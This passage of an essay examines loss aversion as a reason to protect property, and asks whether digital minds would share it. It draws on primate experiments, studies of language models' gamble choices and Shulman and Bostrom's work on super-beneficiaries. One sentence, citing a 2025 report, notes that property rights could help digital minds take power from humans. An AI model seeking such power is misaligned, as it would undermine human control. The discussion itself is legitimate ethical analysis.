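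Expectations can also be excessive. Davidson warns that if people trust the state to step in when conditions change, some may take risks they should avoid, such as buying a house without preparing for a fall in its price. He calls this "morale hazard". Generous compensation could have a similar effect. An owner who knows the state will pay in full might build an expensive extension on the route of a planned railway, so it would make sense to exclude improvements the owner made after learning of the plan.

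### Which holdings have the strongest claim?

The case for extra protection is strongest for homes and personal belongings, because people keep them to use rather than to sell, make plans around them and often can't replace them. It is weaker for a holiday flat that the owner seldom visits, and weaker still for a house that a landlord has always rented out, though the tenants may be strongly attached to it.

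Businesses come next, but they vary a great deal. Procaccia and Segal argue that the owner of a closely held company regards it as their own, while someone with shares in a large public company treats them much like cash. A family farm may deserve almost as much protection as a home, especially if the family lives on it. For a warehouse, the market price and the cost of moving should usually be enough compensation. There is less evidence about property that managers control for others. *Endowment Effects Within Corporate Agency Relationships* points out that earlier experiments had not adequately tested whether the endowment effect operates inside companies.

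Shares and bank balances have a weaker claim to protection. If the state takes shares and pays their market price, the owner can buy similar ones. The investors Merkle studied felt their losses only slightly more strongly than equal gains. But Procaccia and Segal's assumption that people are loss averse about land and not about money is too simple, given the evidence from gambles and falls in income.

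Compensation can't solve the problem when the government takes money, because taking $1,000 and paying it back would achieve nothing. Any loss aversion therefore counts directly against a tax, which must meet the break-even ratio of between 1.2 and 2. Taxing a billionaire's surplus to help people in poverty could easily meet it. Taking a poor family's rent money probably would not, mainly because the family needs it so badly.

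The findings give no reason for extra protection of resources that nobody owns or expects to receive. Many resources in space may be of this kind. Zerbe would give an unowned resource with purely commercial value to the highest bidder. But bids depend partly on wealth, so a government that cares about welfare would have to ask who would benefit most from the resource. The greatest beneficiaries might include digital minds.

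Even a partial sense of ownership can change who should get a property. In an example of Zerbe's, a nature lover and a timber company both want a newly discovered forest. The nature lover would pay 200 for it but, as its owner, would accept no less than 1,000. The company would buy or sell it for 500. If neither feels any ownership, the company values the forest more. If each feels that the forest is half theirs, Zerbe averages each party's buying and selling prices. The nature lover's value is then 600 and the company's is still 500, so the forest should go to the nature lover.

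A paper claim may not be enough to create that sense of ownership. Rachlinski and Jourden cite a pilot study in which people who received vouchers for mugs, rather than the mugs themselves, showed only a weak endowment effect. A certificate for a share of a distant asteroid might produce an equally weak effect, at least until people began to depend on the income from it.

Governments would therefore do less harm by deciding how to share these resources before anyone comes to rely on them. If they give companies permanent mining rights and try to redistribute those rights thirty years later, they will be taking property from its owners.

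## Would artificial minds have loss aversion?

Digital minds might one day own things like mining rights, and a government might take those away too. Whether they would be as averse to such losses as people are depends partly on why people are loss averse. If loss aversion comes with having goals and possessions of any kind, most digital minds would have it. If it is a product of human evolution, a digital mind might have it only because its engineers copied it from people, on purpose or by accident.

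### An evolutionary explanation

Jones and Brosnan (2008), in *Law, Biology, and Property*, suggest that the endowment effect dates from a time when trading was dangerous. Early humans who handed over food might get nothing back, because no court would enforce the deal. Keeping what one had was safer, so natural selection favoured it. Jones and Brosnan compare people in modern markets to moths, which steered well by lights in the sky until streetlamps led them astray.

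They think loss aversion is a poor explanation of the endowment effect, because loss aversion itself still needs explaining. Their own theory predicts that other primates will also show the effect, most strongly for things that mattered to survival, such as food.

They and their colleagues tested this by adapting Knetsch's swaps for 33 chimpanzees. The foods were frozen juice and peanut butter in a plastic pipe, which take a while to eat, and the toys were a rope and a rubber bone. In one session, each chimpanzee chose between the two items. In two others, it received one of them and could swap it for the other. In *The Limits of Endowment Effects in Great Apes* (2011), Kanngiesser, Santos and colleagues ran a similar test on bonobos, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans, with two foods and two sticks for reaching food.

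| Study | Item | Chose it over the other | Kept it when they had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Brosnan | peanut butter | 58% | 79% |
| Jones and Brosnan | frozen juice | 42% | 58% |
| Jones and Brosnan | rubber bone | 74% | 16% |
| Jones and Brosnan | rope | 26% | 10% |
| Kanngiesser and colleagues | banana | 18% | 64% |
| Kanngiesser and colleagues | food pellet | 82% | 95% |
| Kanngiesser and colleagues | plastic stick | 70% | 17% |
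| Kanngiesser and colleagues | wooden stick | 30% | 17% |

The apes were reluctant to give up food but swapped toys and tools freely. Forty-two per cent of the chimpanzees kept both foods, while only one chimpanzee kept both toys. Some may have swapped toys because they enjoyed dealing with the experimenter.

The food results are less clear than they look. Jones and Brosnan counted a chimpanzee as refusing to trade if it took more than one taste, so some of the "owners" may just have been eating. In the other study, 86 per cent of the apes refused to swap a piece of food for an identical piece. A reluctance to let go of food would explain that, but loss aversion doesn't, for the same reason it doesn't explain why Gal's students kept their quarters.

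According to Vanderbilt University's *monkey business* (2013), Jones, Brosnan and colleagues later found that many chimpanzees kept whichever tool they had when they could use it to get food immediately. This conflicts with the results for sticks, so it isn't clear how far the effect extends beyond food.

Capuchin monkeys are much more distant relatives, whose ancestors separated from ours over 30 million years ago. Lakshminaryanan, Chen and Santos (2008), in *Endowment effect in capuchin monkeys*, gave five monkeys either fruit or cereal, which the monkeys liked equally. The monkeys swapped only 1.7 per cent of their fruit for cereal and 15 per cent of their cereal for fruit. They understood that they could trade food, because they gave up more than 80 per cent of either one for a marshmallow treat. Offering an extra oat for the trouble of trading made little difference. Impatience doesn't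 explain the result either, since four of the five kept nearly all their almonds still in the shell when they could have swapped them for ones without shells.

In earlier experiments by the same group, capuchins bought pieces of apple with metal tokens. One trader showed them one piece and handed it over, while another showed two pieces but handed over only one. The monkeys made 79 per cent of their trades with the first trader, which looks like an aversion to losing the second piece. Silberberg, Roma and colleagues (2008) argue that the monkeys were instead responding to a difference in delay. The second trader may have taken longer because he had to remove a piece first.

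Even if the evolutionary theory is right that refusing to trade protected our ancestors from being cheated, an artificial agent trained in a market full of cheats might learn to hold on to what it had for the same reason. The theory also gives no reason to think that losing a thing does extra harm, since refusing to trade could have protected owners even if a loss and an equal gain mattered equally to them.

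### Could evolution have made pain stronger than pleasure?

Shulman and Bostrom make the related argument that, if stronger feelings produce stronger efforts, evolution may have made the pain of injury more intense than any pleasure. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments may lose every chance it had to reproduce. No single meal or mating can gain it nearly as much in the same time, and starving takes weeks. Engineers need not copy this, so they might build minds whose pleasures are as intense as the worst suffering.

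This would widen the range of feelings a digital mind could have, but it wouldn't determine the mind's λ. A mind whose best moments are as good as its worst are bad might still lose 2 units of well-being when someone took away some of its memory storage, and gain only 1 when someone gave it the same amount. Conversely, a person's worst agony could be far more intense than their greatest joy even if losing $100 affected them no more than winning $100.

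The reason for the asymmetry might also be weaker for a digital mind. If it had a recent backup, it would lose little in a fire that destroyed its computer, so its designers would have less need to make damage agonizing.

### What do language models choose?

Researchers have run many of the same tests on language models, though nobody has shown that these systems have interests that matter morally. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (June 2026), Marks and Vollberg gave nine models choices between a sure amount and an even chance of two outcomes, with stakes of up to £12. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Across the nine models, λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, so some chose as though losses weighed slightly less than gains, and none reached the human average of about 2 from the larger meta-analysis.

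Five of the nine models took the gamble at least 94 per cent of the time when it was worth more on average than the sure amount. When the two were worth the same, most took the sure amount. This shows caution, but a loss-neutral agent could break ties the same way.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, found a much wider range of λ, from 0.01 for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to about 1.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4 for GPT-5 Mini. The extremes probably reflect the method more than the models. Wang and colleagues treat the values of 0.01 as signs of irregular choices, and by their criteria prospect theory fitted two of the seven models too poorly to be useful. They also told GPT-5 Mini and Gemini not to calculate expected values, which would have been the easiest way to make loss-neutral choices.

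Their formula also has no separate number for decisiveness, meaning how consistently a model picks the option it values more. A model that reliably refuses bets may therefore get a high λ partly because it is consistent. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) warns of a similar problem in gambles that offer only losses.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that models that reason at length before answering made more consistent choices than models that don't. One of the reasoning models, Qwen3 4B, showed little loss aversion and reversed the endowment effect, naming lower prices to sell an object than to buy it. Other reasoning models behaved similarly.

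### How easily do the results change?

A language model's λ can change after it reads a single paragraph, just as a person's can vary with the wording of a question or the range of a list. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, had GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B accept or refuse coin tosses that would win $6 or lose between $2 and $10. In some cases, the models first read about an invented experiment in which most people were loss averse, or one in which most were loss tolerant. In others, they read the abstract of a real meta-analysis.

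| What the model read first | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Invented experiment, loss-averse people | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| Invented experiment, loss-tolerant people | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| Abstract reporting an average λ of 1.96 | 1.79 | 1.17 |
| Abstract reporting an average λ of 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

GPT-4o had a λ of 1.09 when it was given nothing to read. The researchers' method of calculating λ would give almost the same value to a loss-neutral agent that refused fair bets. An agent that would risk $5 but not $6 to win $6 gets the average of 6/5 and 6/6, which is 1.1.

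The results with real abstracts are weaker evidence than they seem, because the models had instructions to answer using only the information in the text. A model that copied the reported bias may just have been following those instructions. The invented experiments came without that instruction and still changed both models' choices. The stated number of participants, 43 or 10,583, made no difference.

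Emotional wording can have an even larger effect. When Tak and colleagues prompted Qwen3 4B to show fear, it refused every gamble, so they couldn't calculate a λ. They got a milder, more human-like change by adding a pattern associated with fear directly to the model's internal activity. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025), however, telling models to answer as a person of a particular age or gender did not appear to affect their loss aversion.

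Describing an outcome as a loss doesn't always have the expected effect either. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested models in auctions where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid what the item is worth. The models underbid by an average of 2.67, and by about 3.4 when the instructions mentioned losses or said that any payment would come out of money the bidder already had. The paper calls this the opposite of what simple loss aversion predicts. That is debatable for the second wording, since a bidder who feels a payment as a loss has a reason to bid less.

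### What do language models report?

Marks and Vollberg also asked their models to rate how winning or losing various sums would feel, from −50 for very unhappy to 50 for very happy. When they asked about one outcome at a time, eight of the nine models rated gains more strongly than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash rated wins of £6 to £12 at about 50, but losses of the same size at only about −26. People doing the same kind of task rate gains and losses about equally strongly.

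This pattern also depended on how the researchers asked. When two of the models rated all the outcomes in a single prompt, the preference for gains disappeared in GPT-5 Nano, and Kimi K2.5 rated losses slightly more strongly than gains. Choosing between options always involves a comparison, which may be why the asymmetry in the separate ratings doesn't appear in the models' choices. Marks and Vollberg therefore don't conclude that ratings and choices come from separate values. They also say the ratings are not evidence that the models feel anything.

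### Where could these patterns come from?

Language models learn to predict text that people wrote, so they may reproduce what people say about gains and losses. Yechiam and Tarabeih show that this imitation can be shallow. They told models that two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, had equal value, and that people preferred 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas. Since the currencies had equal value, people could prefer the 28 Tenits simply because it was the larger sum, without liking Tenits more. But the models then favoured Tenits in their own choices, and GPT-4o's explanation was always that people preferred them.

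Imitating text needn't produce loss aversion. Positive words are more common than negative ones in many languages, and Marks and Vollberg suggest that this could explain why models rate gains so strongly. They also tested a version of Llama 3.1 405B trained only to continue text. It rated a £5 gain at about 41 and a £5 loss at about −32. If this result holds up, later training to follow instructions or please users can't be the only cause of the strong ratings for gains, but the result comes from one model and a slightly different prompt.

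Those later stages often use people's ratings of a model's answers, which may reward an agreeable tone. Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful could explain the reversed endowment effect, because a helpful seller would ask for a fair price instead of the highest one. They didn't test this by comparing the same model before and after such training.

Some training methods borrow directly from prospect theory. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, introduced in 2024, uses answers that people have marked as good or bad. Relative to a reference point, a change in the model counts as a gain if it makes a good answer more likely and as a loss if it makes a bad answer more likely. Developers can weight the two kinds of answer differently, for instance to compensate for having fewer examples of one kind.

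If a model's developers make bad answers count twice as much as good ones in training, they change how strongly each example affects the model. What the model learns to do still depends on which answers people approved of. If people approved of taking every bet that makes money on average, training would push the model towards loss-neutral choices, despite the double weight on bad answers.

### Choosing, reporting and being harmed

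An agent can choose as though losses weigh more than gains without being harmed more by them. Marks and Vollberg mention a trading platform that lets customers authorize AI agents to trade for them. A customer might tell such an agent to refuse any bet unless the possible gain was at least twice the possible loss. The agent's choices would imply a λ of about 2, but the customer would be the one losing money.

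A language model's report that losses feel worse is also weak evidence, because models have learned from many human descriptions of losing things and could produce a convincing account of grief whether or not they felt any. Reports that point the other way are weak for the same reason, so we shouldn't conclude from Gemini's high ratings for gains that it enjoys winning money more than it minds losing it.

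Before measuring how much a loss affects a language model, we would have to show that a loss can harm it at all. We can skip this step with people because we know they have feelings and interests. A hedonist would want evidence that the model has pleasant and unpleasant experiences. Researchers have found patterns inside models that encode sentiment or the value of outcomes, but a system could represent the badness of a loss without suffering from it.

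A preference theorist might be satisfied with less, since on some views a mind can have preferences without being conscious. But the preferences would have to belong to the mind itself. GPT-4o's λ rises from 1.04 to 1.79 when the model reads a different abstract, so it's hard to say which figure, if either, reflects one of the model's own preferences. A λ that stayed the same across many prompts would be better evidence, particularly if it did so even when the instructions rewarded a different choice.

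If digital minds come to have interests of their own, their designers could choose whether to make them loss averse. A close copy of a human brain would probably share our aversion to losses. A company might build loss aversion into an assistant to keep it from taking risks its users would regret. Another company might train its agents to maximize average returns, which would favour weighing gains and losses equally (λ = 1). Nothing in the evidence rules out minds that weigh gains more than losses.

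But designers may not get what they intend. As far as we know, nobody set out to make models that rate gains more strongly than losses or sell things for less than they would pay for them. A developer who wanted to build a loss-neutral mind would have to check how losses affected it, and offering it bets on coin tosses would test only its choices.

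## Does the case weaken if the digital minds that gain have no loss aversion?

When property passes from a human to a digital mind, only the human loses anything, so the digital mind's attitude to losses makes no difference. The human's claim to keep the property is therefore no stronger against a digital mind that weighs losses and equal gains the same, even though losing it would hurt the human more than it would hurt such a mind.

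Suppose gaining a unit of some resource raises a human's welfare by 1 and losing it lowers their welfare by 2, so λ is 2. Let g be the welfare a digital mind would gain from the same unit, and λD its own loss aversion coefficient. If the digital mind wasn't expecting the unit, transferring it from the human changes total welfare by g − 2, whatever the value of λD. When g is 1.5, the total falls by 0.5, so the human should keep the unit. When g is 1,000, the total rises by 998. The human's loss aversion hardly matters at that scale, since without it the total would rise by 999.

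λD does matter when the digital mind has something to lose. If a government takes a unit from it and gives the unit to a human, the human gains 1 and the digital mind loses λD × g.

| Digital mind's λD | Moving the unit from human to digital mind raises the total if | Moving it from digital mind to human raises the total if |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (loss-averse) | g is above 2 | g is below 0.5 |
| 1 (loss-neutral) | g is above 2 | g is below 1 |
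| 0.5 (loss-tolerant) | g is above 2 | g is below 2 |

If the human and the digital mind are both loss-averse, the unit should stay with whoever has it when g is between 0.5 and 2. If the digital mind is loss-neutral, that range shrinks to between 1 and 2, because only the digital mind's holdings become less protected. Losses still matter to a loss-neutral mind. If g is 1,000, it loses 1,000 when a unit is taken from it, and a human who received the unit would gain 1.

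When λD is below 0.5, the sums can imply that a government could increase welfare for ever by passing a unit back and forth. If λD is 0.25 and g is 3, moving the unit to the digital mind raises the total by 1, and moving it back raises the total by another 0.25. Two loss-tolerant humans would produce the same result. Hardly anyone would accept such transfers as a policy, so we should be wary of treating a low λ from someone's bets as a measure of how little losses harm them.

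### When both sides are counting on the same thing

Suppose someone leaves an unclear will, and a nephew and a digital assistant were both counting on the money. Whoever doesn't get it will feel a loss. For each unit, that loss is 2 for the nephew and λD × g for the assistant, so the money should go to the assistant if g is greater than 2 divided by λD. If the assistant is as loss-averse as the nephew, the break-even value of g is 1. If it is loss-neutral, the break-even value is 2, so here its neutrality favours the nephew. Kőszegi and Rabin's fuller model gives the same two break-even values when η is 1 and the nephew's λ is 3.

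If loss aversion strengthens a mind's claim, developers have a reason to build minds that hate losing. With a loss-aversion coefficient (λD) of 10, the assistant should get the money even if it would benefit only a quarter as much as the nephew. Making copies of the assistant wouldn't strengthen its claim in the same way. If a thousand copies all expect the money, 999 of them will be disappointed whether the nephew or the remaining copy gets it, so the choice still depends on one copy's loss and the nephew's. But the other copies' disappointment makes both outcomes worse, which is a reason not to raise their hopes.

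Most property law protects owners in general, regardless of how much each would mind a loss. If nearly all owners were loss-neutral digital minds, loss aversion would give such a law little support. With one human for every 99 digital minds, the average λ would be 1.01, so a transfer would do good on average if the recipient benefited from the property over 1 per cent more than the loser had. But the humans would still have a λ of 2, so the law could protect human homes strongly while letting most other property change hands more easily.

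Digital minds would also need some protection for reasons unrelated to loss aversion. A loss-neutral mind that expects someone to seize its servers has little reason to maintain them, and if it runs on those servers, losing them could kill it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a case for letting digital people own property, make contracts and sue humans, because such rights could prevent massive harms. It adds that some rights could help digital minds take power from humans.

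### Stronger pleasures or milder pains?

Engineers could make a mind loss-neutral by strengthening its response to gains or by weakening its response to losses. The table starts with a digital mind that responds to a unit exactly as a human does.

| Design | Value of gaining a unit | Cost of losing a unit | Change in total if a human's unit goes to this mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like a human | 1 | 2 | −1 |
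| Milder pains | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Stronger pleasures | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Milder pains leave g unchanged, so the human's claim is as strong as before. Stronger pleasures double g, which brings the transfer to the break-even point, and any further increase would favor the transfer. Shulman and Bostrom's suggestion that engineers could make pleasures as intense as the worst pains therefore weakens the human case by raising g, and the disappearance of loss aversion is only a side effect.

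The two loss-neutral designs would accept and refuse the same bets, because choices show only how a mind's losses compare with its own gains. To tell the designs apart, we would have to compare the strength of feelings in different minds, and there is no agreed way to do that. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a critical forum post, expresses doubt that the most intense possible pleasure differs between conscious minds at all. If it doesn't, engineers could raise g by making pleasures more frequent or making them take fewer resources to produce, but not by making the best ones more intense.

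A commenter replied that one person's worst pain might be 20 times as intense as their greatest pleasure, and another's 40 times. No rescaling could then make both ends of the two people's scales match. The post's author accepted that this probably defeats the simplest way of putting everyone on one scale. The commenter also suggested starting with a digital copy of a human brain and making a series of changes that each intensify its experiences. This might show that the altered mind feels more intensely than the original, though perhaps not by how much.

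### Who should bear the risk?

A person with a λ of 2 values an even chance of gaining or losing 100 at −50, because the possible loss counts as 200 and the possible gain as 100, while a loss-neutral mind values the same gamble at zero. If the two share an uncertain income, both can benefit when the digital mind takes the risk.

Suppose a human and a digital mind own a business that is equally likely to make 300 or 100 this year. Each regards 100 as a normal share, but only the human is loss-averse, counting losses twice as heavily as gains. If they split the profit equally, each gets 150 or 50, which the human counts as a gain of 50 or a loss of 100, for an average loss of 25. Giving the human a fixed 100 and the digital mind whatever remains would remove that loss. The human should even prefer a fixed 90, which counts as a loss of only 20, and the digital mind would then be 10 better off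 on average. This is an argument for giving humans fixed claims, such as pensions or guaranteed rents, and giving loss-neutral digital minds the shares that rise and fall.

Economists usually reach a similar conclusion from the diminishing value of money. Harvard's *legal theory* reproduces an example from a 1987 book by Steven Shavell, in which someone with 30,000 faces a 10 per cent chance of losing 10,000. The person pays a risk-neutral party 1,100 to bear any loss. Both are better off, since the risk-neutral party makes 100 on average and the other person avoids a loss that would hurt disproportionately.

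Loss aversion alone wouldn't make that deal attractive, because the fee is a loss too. On the straight-line value function with a λ of 2, the risk has a value of −2,000 and the fee has a value of −2,200. So loss aversion favours fixed claims when an income could go up or down, but it gives no extra reason to insure against a risk that can only make someone poorer.

If humans still work for pay, their wages raise the same issue. In *Binary payment schemes*, Herweg, Müller and Weinschenk (2010) found that the best contract for a loss-averse worker has only two levels of pay, even when the employer can measure performance in fine detail. Each extra level adds another outcome the worker might be disappointed to miss, but little incentive. In *Intertemporal incentives under loss aversion*, Macera modeled repeated work and found that it can be best to pay a fixed wage now and make only later pay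 uncertain.

A fixed claim is safe only if the party that owes it stays solvent. *The Dynamics of Optimal Risk Sharing* (2014) points out that a risk-neutral party who repeatedly insures someone in full is certain to go bankrupt eventually. A digital mind with reserves of 300 that has an even chance of gaining or losing 100 each year has a one in eight chance of losing everything within three years. The person it insures may therefore be better off bearing part of the risk when the insurer's reserves are low, so that the insurance lasts.

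Loss-tolerant digital minds would be even less reliable. A fair gamble of plus or minus 100 is worth an average of 25 to a mind with a λD of 0.5, so two such minds would want to bet against each other. Lauzier, Lin and colleagues (2024) proved in *Optimal risk sharing, equilibria, and welfare with empirically realistic risk attitudes* that winner-take-all is the efficient way for people who like risk in general to share wealth. If several such people each own an equal part of a fortune, they would all prefer to roll a die for all of it. They will go on gambling until they reach some limit, such as ruin. Lauzier and colleagues give the example of Nick Leeson, a trader who kept gambling to recover his losses until he ruined Barings Bank in 1995. Human pensions shouldn't depend on the solvency of minds like these, even if every bet they make benefits them on average.

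### How much more could digital minds gain?

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 experts, including philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters. They asked what share of digital minds' welfare would come from minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare, ten years after the first digital mind. The most common answer was zero and the median was 7.5 per cent, but the mean was 23.1 per cent because a minority expected a much larger share. Sceptics doubted that anyone could build such minds so soon or would have a commercial reason to. Some questioned whether a capacity 1,000 times a human's is a meaningful idea.

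This scepticism is notable because the sample probably contains too many people who think digital minds are likely or important, as Caviola and Saad acknowledge. But the question was about how much welfare a single mind can have, whereas g measures how much welfare a unit of resources can produce. A mind with 1,000 times a human's capacity that also uses 1,000 times the resources would have a g of about 1. In the example where a month of one human's energy sustains ten digital minds for a year, g would be 120 if each month of life were equally valuable, though none of the ten has a greater capacity for welfare than a human. The experts did expect large numbers of digital minds, with a median estimate that their combined capacity could equal that of a billion humans within five years of the first one.

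When g is high because of the number of minds that gain, it matters whether the extra minds already exist. Using the energy to keep ten existing minds running benefits them. If the minds don't exist yet, the energy creates new lives, and people disagree about whether that is a reason to take anything from anyone. A strict person-affecting view counts only benefits and harms to people who exist or will exist anyway, so creating happy minds adds nothing and g would be zero. Shulman and Bostrom think most people would reject the strict view because it could imply that we have no reason to protect future generations from climate change, but they allow that existing people might deserve some extra weight.

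That extra weight would help humans only against minds that don't exist yet. Shulman and Bostrom think companies might delete older digital minds very quickly and reuse the hardware for newer ones. A mind that was about to be deleted but could otherwise live for centuries would have a strong claim to resources on almost any view.

### Losing a livelihood

A λ measured in small bets is a poor guide to the harm of losing one's livelihood, because people need their last remaining units of resources much more than the first ones they lose. Logarithmic utility roughly models how the harm grows as more is taken. Suppose a human starts with 100 units, and a digital mind gains g times as much from each unit as the human would gain from one more at the start. The table shows how many units the human has left when further transfers stop raising total utility.

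| g | Human keeps if λ = 1 | Human keeps if λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67 | 100 |
| 5 | 20 | 40 |
| 100 | 1 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Once g is 2 or more, a λ of 2 doubles what the human keeps. This is a large difference when g is 5, but when g is 1,000 the human still loses 99.8 per cent of their property instead of 99.9 per cent. If the human needs one unit to stay alive, they die in both cases, and λ would have to be 10 for them to survive.

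People may well be that averse to losing everything, and no experiment has measured λ for such a loss. But if the objection is right, it supports protecting people from destitution, and gives little support for protecting those who could lose a great deal and still live well. It also applies to digital minds, because a loss-neutral mind may need its last server as badly as a human needs food, and so would also have a claim to a minimum of resources.

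### What would humans keep?

Shulman and Bostrom write that, from a simple utilitarian perspective, humans ought to transfer everything to super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once it is no longer useful, though they don't endorse this as a policy. They also think that more widely accepted principles could threaten humans. If digital minds multiplied quickly, an equal basic income for every citizen would have to fall below what a human needs to survive, and giving every citizen a vote would soon put digital minds in control of the system of property rights.

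Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. A utilitarian who wanted super-beneficiaries to have everything would get 99.99 per cent of what they hoped for. Shulman and Bostrom think the outcome might also be at least 90 per cent as good for humans as owning everything, because digital minds could make the world much richer. If total wealth grew a millionfold, 0.01 per cent of it would be 100 times everything in the world today.

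*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* criticises the original paper for not explaining where the 90 per cent comes from, and suggests that the figure may rely on the diminishing value of resources. Logarithmic utility isn't enough to produce it. If we measure welfare from bare subsistence, having 0.01 per cent of the resources is 90 per cent as good as having all of them only when the total is about 10<sup>40</sup> times what humans need to subsist. The figure is more plausible if human welfare levels off faster than the logarithm, for instance because a second galaxy would add little to anyone's welfare.

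Loss aversion could make the compromise look either generous or terrible, depending on what humans compare it with. It would give them 100 times what they own now, which is an enormous gain, but if they expect to own everything, getting 0.01 per cent counts as losing nearly all of it.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest several possible minimum shares for humanity. They find a fantastically good life for everybody the most plausible. A more demanding minimum is a quadrillionth of all accessible resources for each person, or 0.0008 per cent of the total for eight billion people. The most demanding is that present-day humanity should control a significant fraction, such as 10 per cent. Because 10 per cent is more than 10,000 times 0.0008 per cent, doubling what humans should keep wouldn't settle which minimum is right.

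Shulman and Bostrom defend human property without mentioning loss aversion. They argue that keeping human property rights could be a wise practical compromise, whether or not it is ideal in moral theory, because it would reduce conflict and allow for the chance that the utilitarian is wrong. They compare it to supporting groups with expensive needs, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. This is a better defence against a super-beneficiary than any plausible λ, because it doesn't depend on g being small.

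Loss aversion does add to the case for protecting expectations if property keeps changing hands. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if wars, revolutions and expropriations came as often in digital time as they have in human history, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them. If expropriations have come once a century and digital society runs 1,000 times faster, there would be one about every five weeks, or 800 in an 80-year life.

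If 400 of these transfers took a unit of resources from a human and the other 400 gave it back, the human would lose 2 units of welfare each time the resource was taken and gain 1 each time it was returned, ending 400 worse off. A digital mind without loss aversion would gain g and lose g equally often, so total welfare would fall by 400 however large g is. People might learn not to count on keeping anything, which would soften each loss but make it impossible to plan a life. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that human security would require extremely stable institutions. Even a government that gave most resources to super-beneficiaries would have good reason to leave the human share alone after setting it.

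### Could developers make minds cheap to dispossess?

A company that wanted to take things from digital minds might build them without loss aversion. If they valued a unit at g, losing it would harm them by g, rather than by the 2g it would if they were as loss-averse as humans. A government that used λD to decide how much protection each mind deserved would reward the company for this choice.

In *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) objects more broadly to building minds for our convenience. He discusses Klara, the robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who wants only to serve the child who owns her. Klara is happy, but Schwitzgebel thinks it would be wrong to build her because she can't value herself as anyone's equal. He concedes that a classical utilitarian will probably disagree, since a world of delighted servants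 contains a lot of pleasure and little suffering.

A mind without loss aversion isn't necessarily like Klara. Schwitzgebel describes a custodian at his university who is content with a modest job and rides his motorcycle through the desert at weekends. He argues that a self-respecting robot could choose the same life, but wouldn't give up its motorcycle just because a human wanted it. A loss-neutral robot would have good reason to refuse, because it would lose something valuable and get nothing in return. It could also notice threats quickly. *Prosocial Gains and Losses* reports that even small losses raise people's arousal and brain activity, without necessarily making them weigh losses more heavily than gains. Schwitzgebel's objection applies when designers also remove the will to resist.

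Bales (2024) argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that giving a mind certain desires because they serve its creator's interests impairs its autonomy, whatever those desires are. On his view, the designers' reasons for making a mind loss-neutral would therefore matter. It might be acceptable to do this so that the mind can invest calmly and live well, but wrong to do it so that the mind is easier to rob.

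Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defends designing robots that want to serve people. Pruss (2026), by contrast, argues that making a person for any purpose treats that person as a mere means, even if the purpose is for them to live freely. If he is right, we shouldn't build digital persons at all, whether or not they are loss-averse.

In reply to this kind of worry, Shulman and Bostrom say that programmers have no neutral default. Whoever builds a mind does have to give it some attitude to losses, but the law doesn't have to reward the attitude they choose. It could give digital minds the same protection whatever their λD, which would also remove the incentive to build minds that hate losing. This would lead to some wrong decisions when g is close to the break-even point, but for super-beneficiaries λD hardly ever changes the result.

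### Would unequal protection be discrimination?

If the law protected human property more strongly than digital property, digital minds could complain of discrimination. Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, argue that two beings can deserve different moral consideration only if they differ in a relevant way. Bostrom and Shulman similarly propose that two beings with the same functions and conscious experience have the same moral status, whether they run on neurons or chips.

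But equal status doesn't always require equal treatment. Bostrom and Shulman point out that doctors might give a life-saving treatment to a younger patient who will benefit more from it, without thinking that the older one matters less. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* adds that many countries pay disability benefits and few people think this discriminates against everyone else. If losing a home harms a human more than losing a similar holding harms a digital mind, the same reasoning would justify protecting the home more strongly.

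The reply justifies protecting beings that suffer more from losses, which isn't the same as protecting humans. A digital copy of a human brain would presumably have a human's loss aversion, so it should get a human's protection. About half of the Americans in Chapman and colleagues' surveys were loss-tolerant when they gambled, and if losses harmed them less, they would deserve less protection than the copy. A law that based protection on species would treat both unfairly, though it would be much easier to apply than one that tested everybody.

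Humans also can't rely on this reply only when it suits them. If different interests justify different treatment, a mind that gains 1,000 from a unit has a stronger claim to it than a human who loses 2. Shulman and Bostrom say explicitly that differences between minds can't justify treating one worse when its needs are weightier than a human's. Someone who wants to protect human property from such a mind needs another reason, such as a promise or the value of a stable compromise.

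### Could we change humans instead?

Loss aversion in humans may not be fixed either. *Do stress hormones influence choice?*, a review of drug trials, describes a study in which people became less loss-averse after taking propranolol, a drug that blocks some effects of adrenaline. Another study found no direct effect, but a similar pattern after accounting for dose. If a pill could reduce λ from 2 to 1, one might argue that the state should offer the pill rather than leave resources with people who benefit less from them.

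A drug that makes people accept more bets might not make them suffer less when they lose a home, and being less troubled by losses could be dangerous. *Reduced loss aversion in pathological gambling and alcohol dependence* (Genauck, Quester and colleagues, 2017) compared 19 pathological gamblers and 15 people with alcohol dependence with 17 healthy people. Both patient groups were less loss-averse than the healthy group. The study was small and can't show that low loss aversion caused the patients' problems, but it is a reason not to assume that people would be better off without loss aversion.

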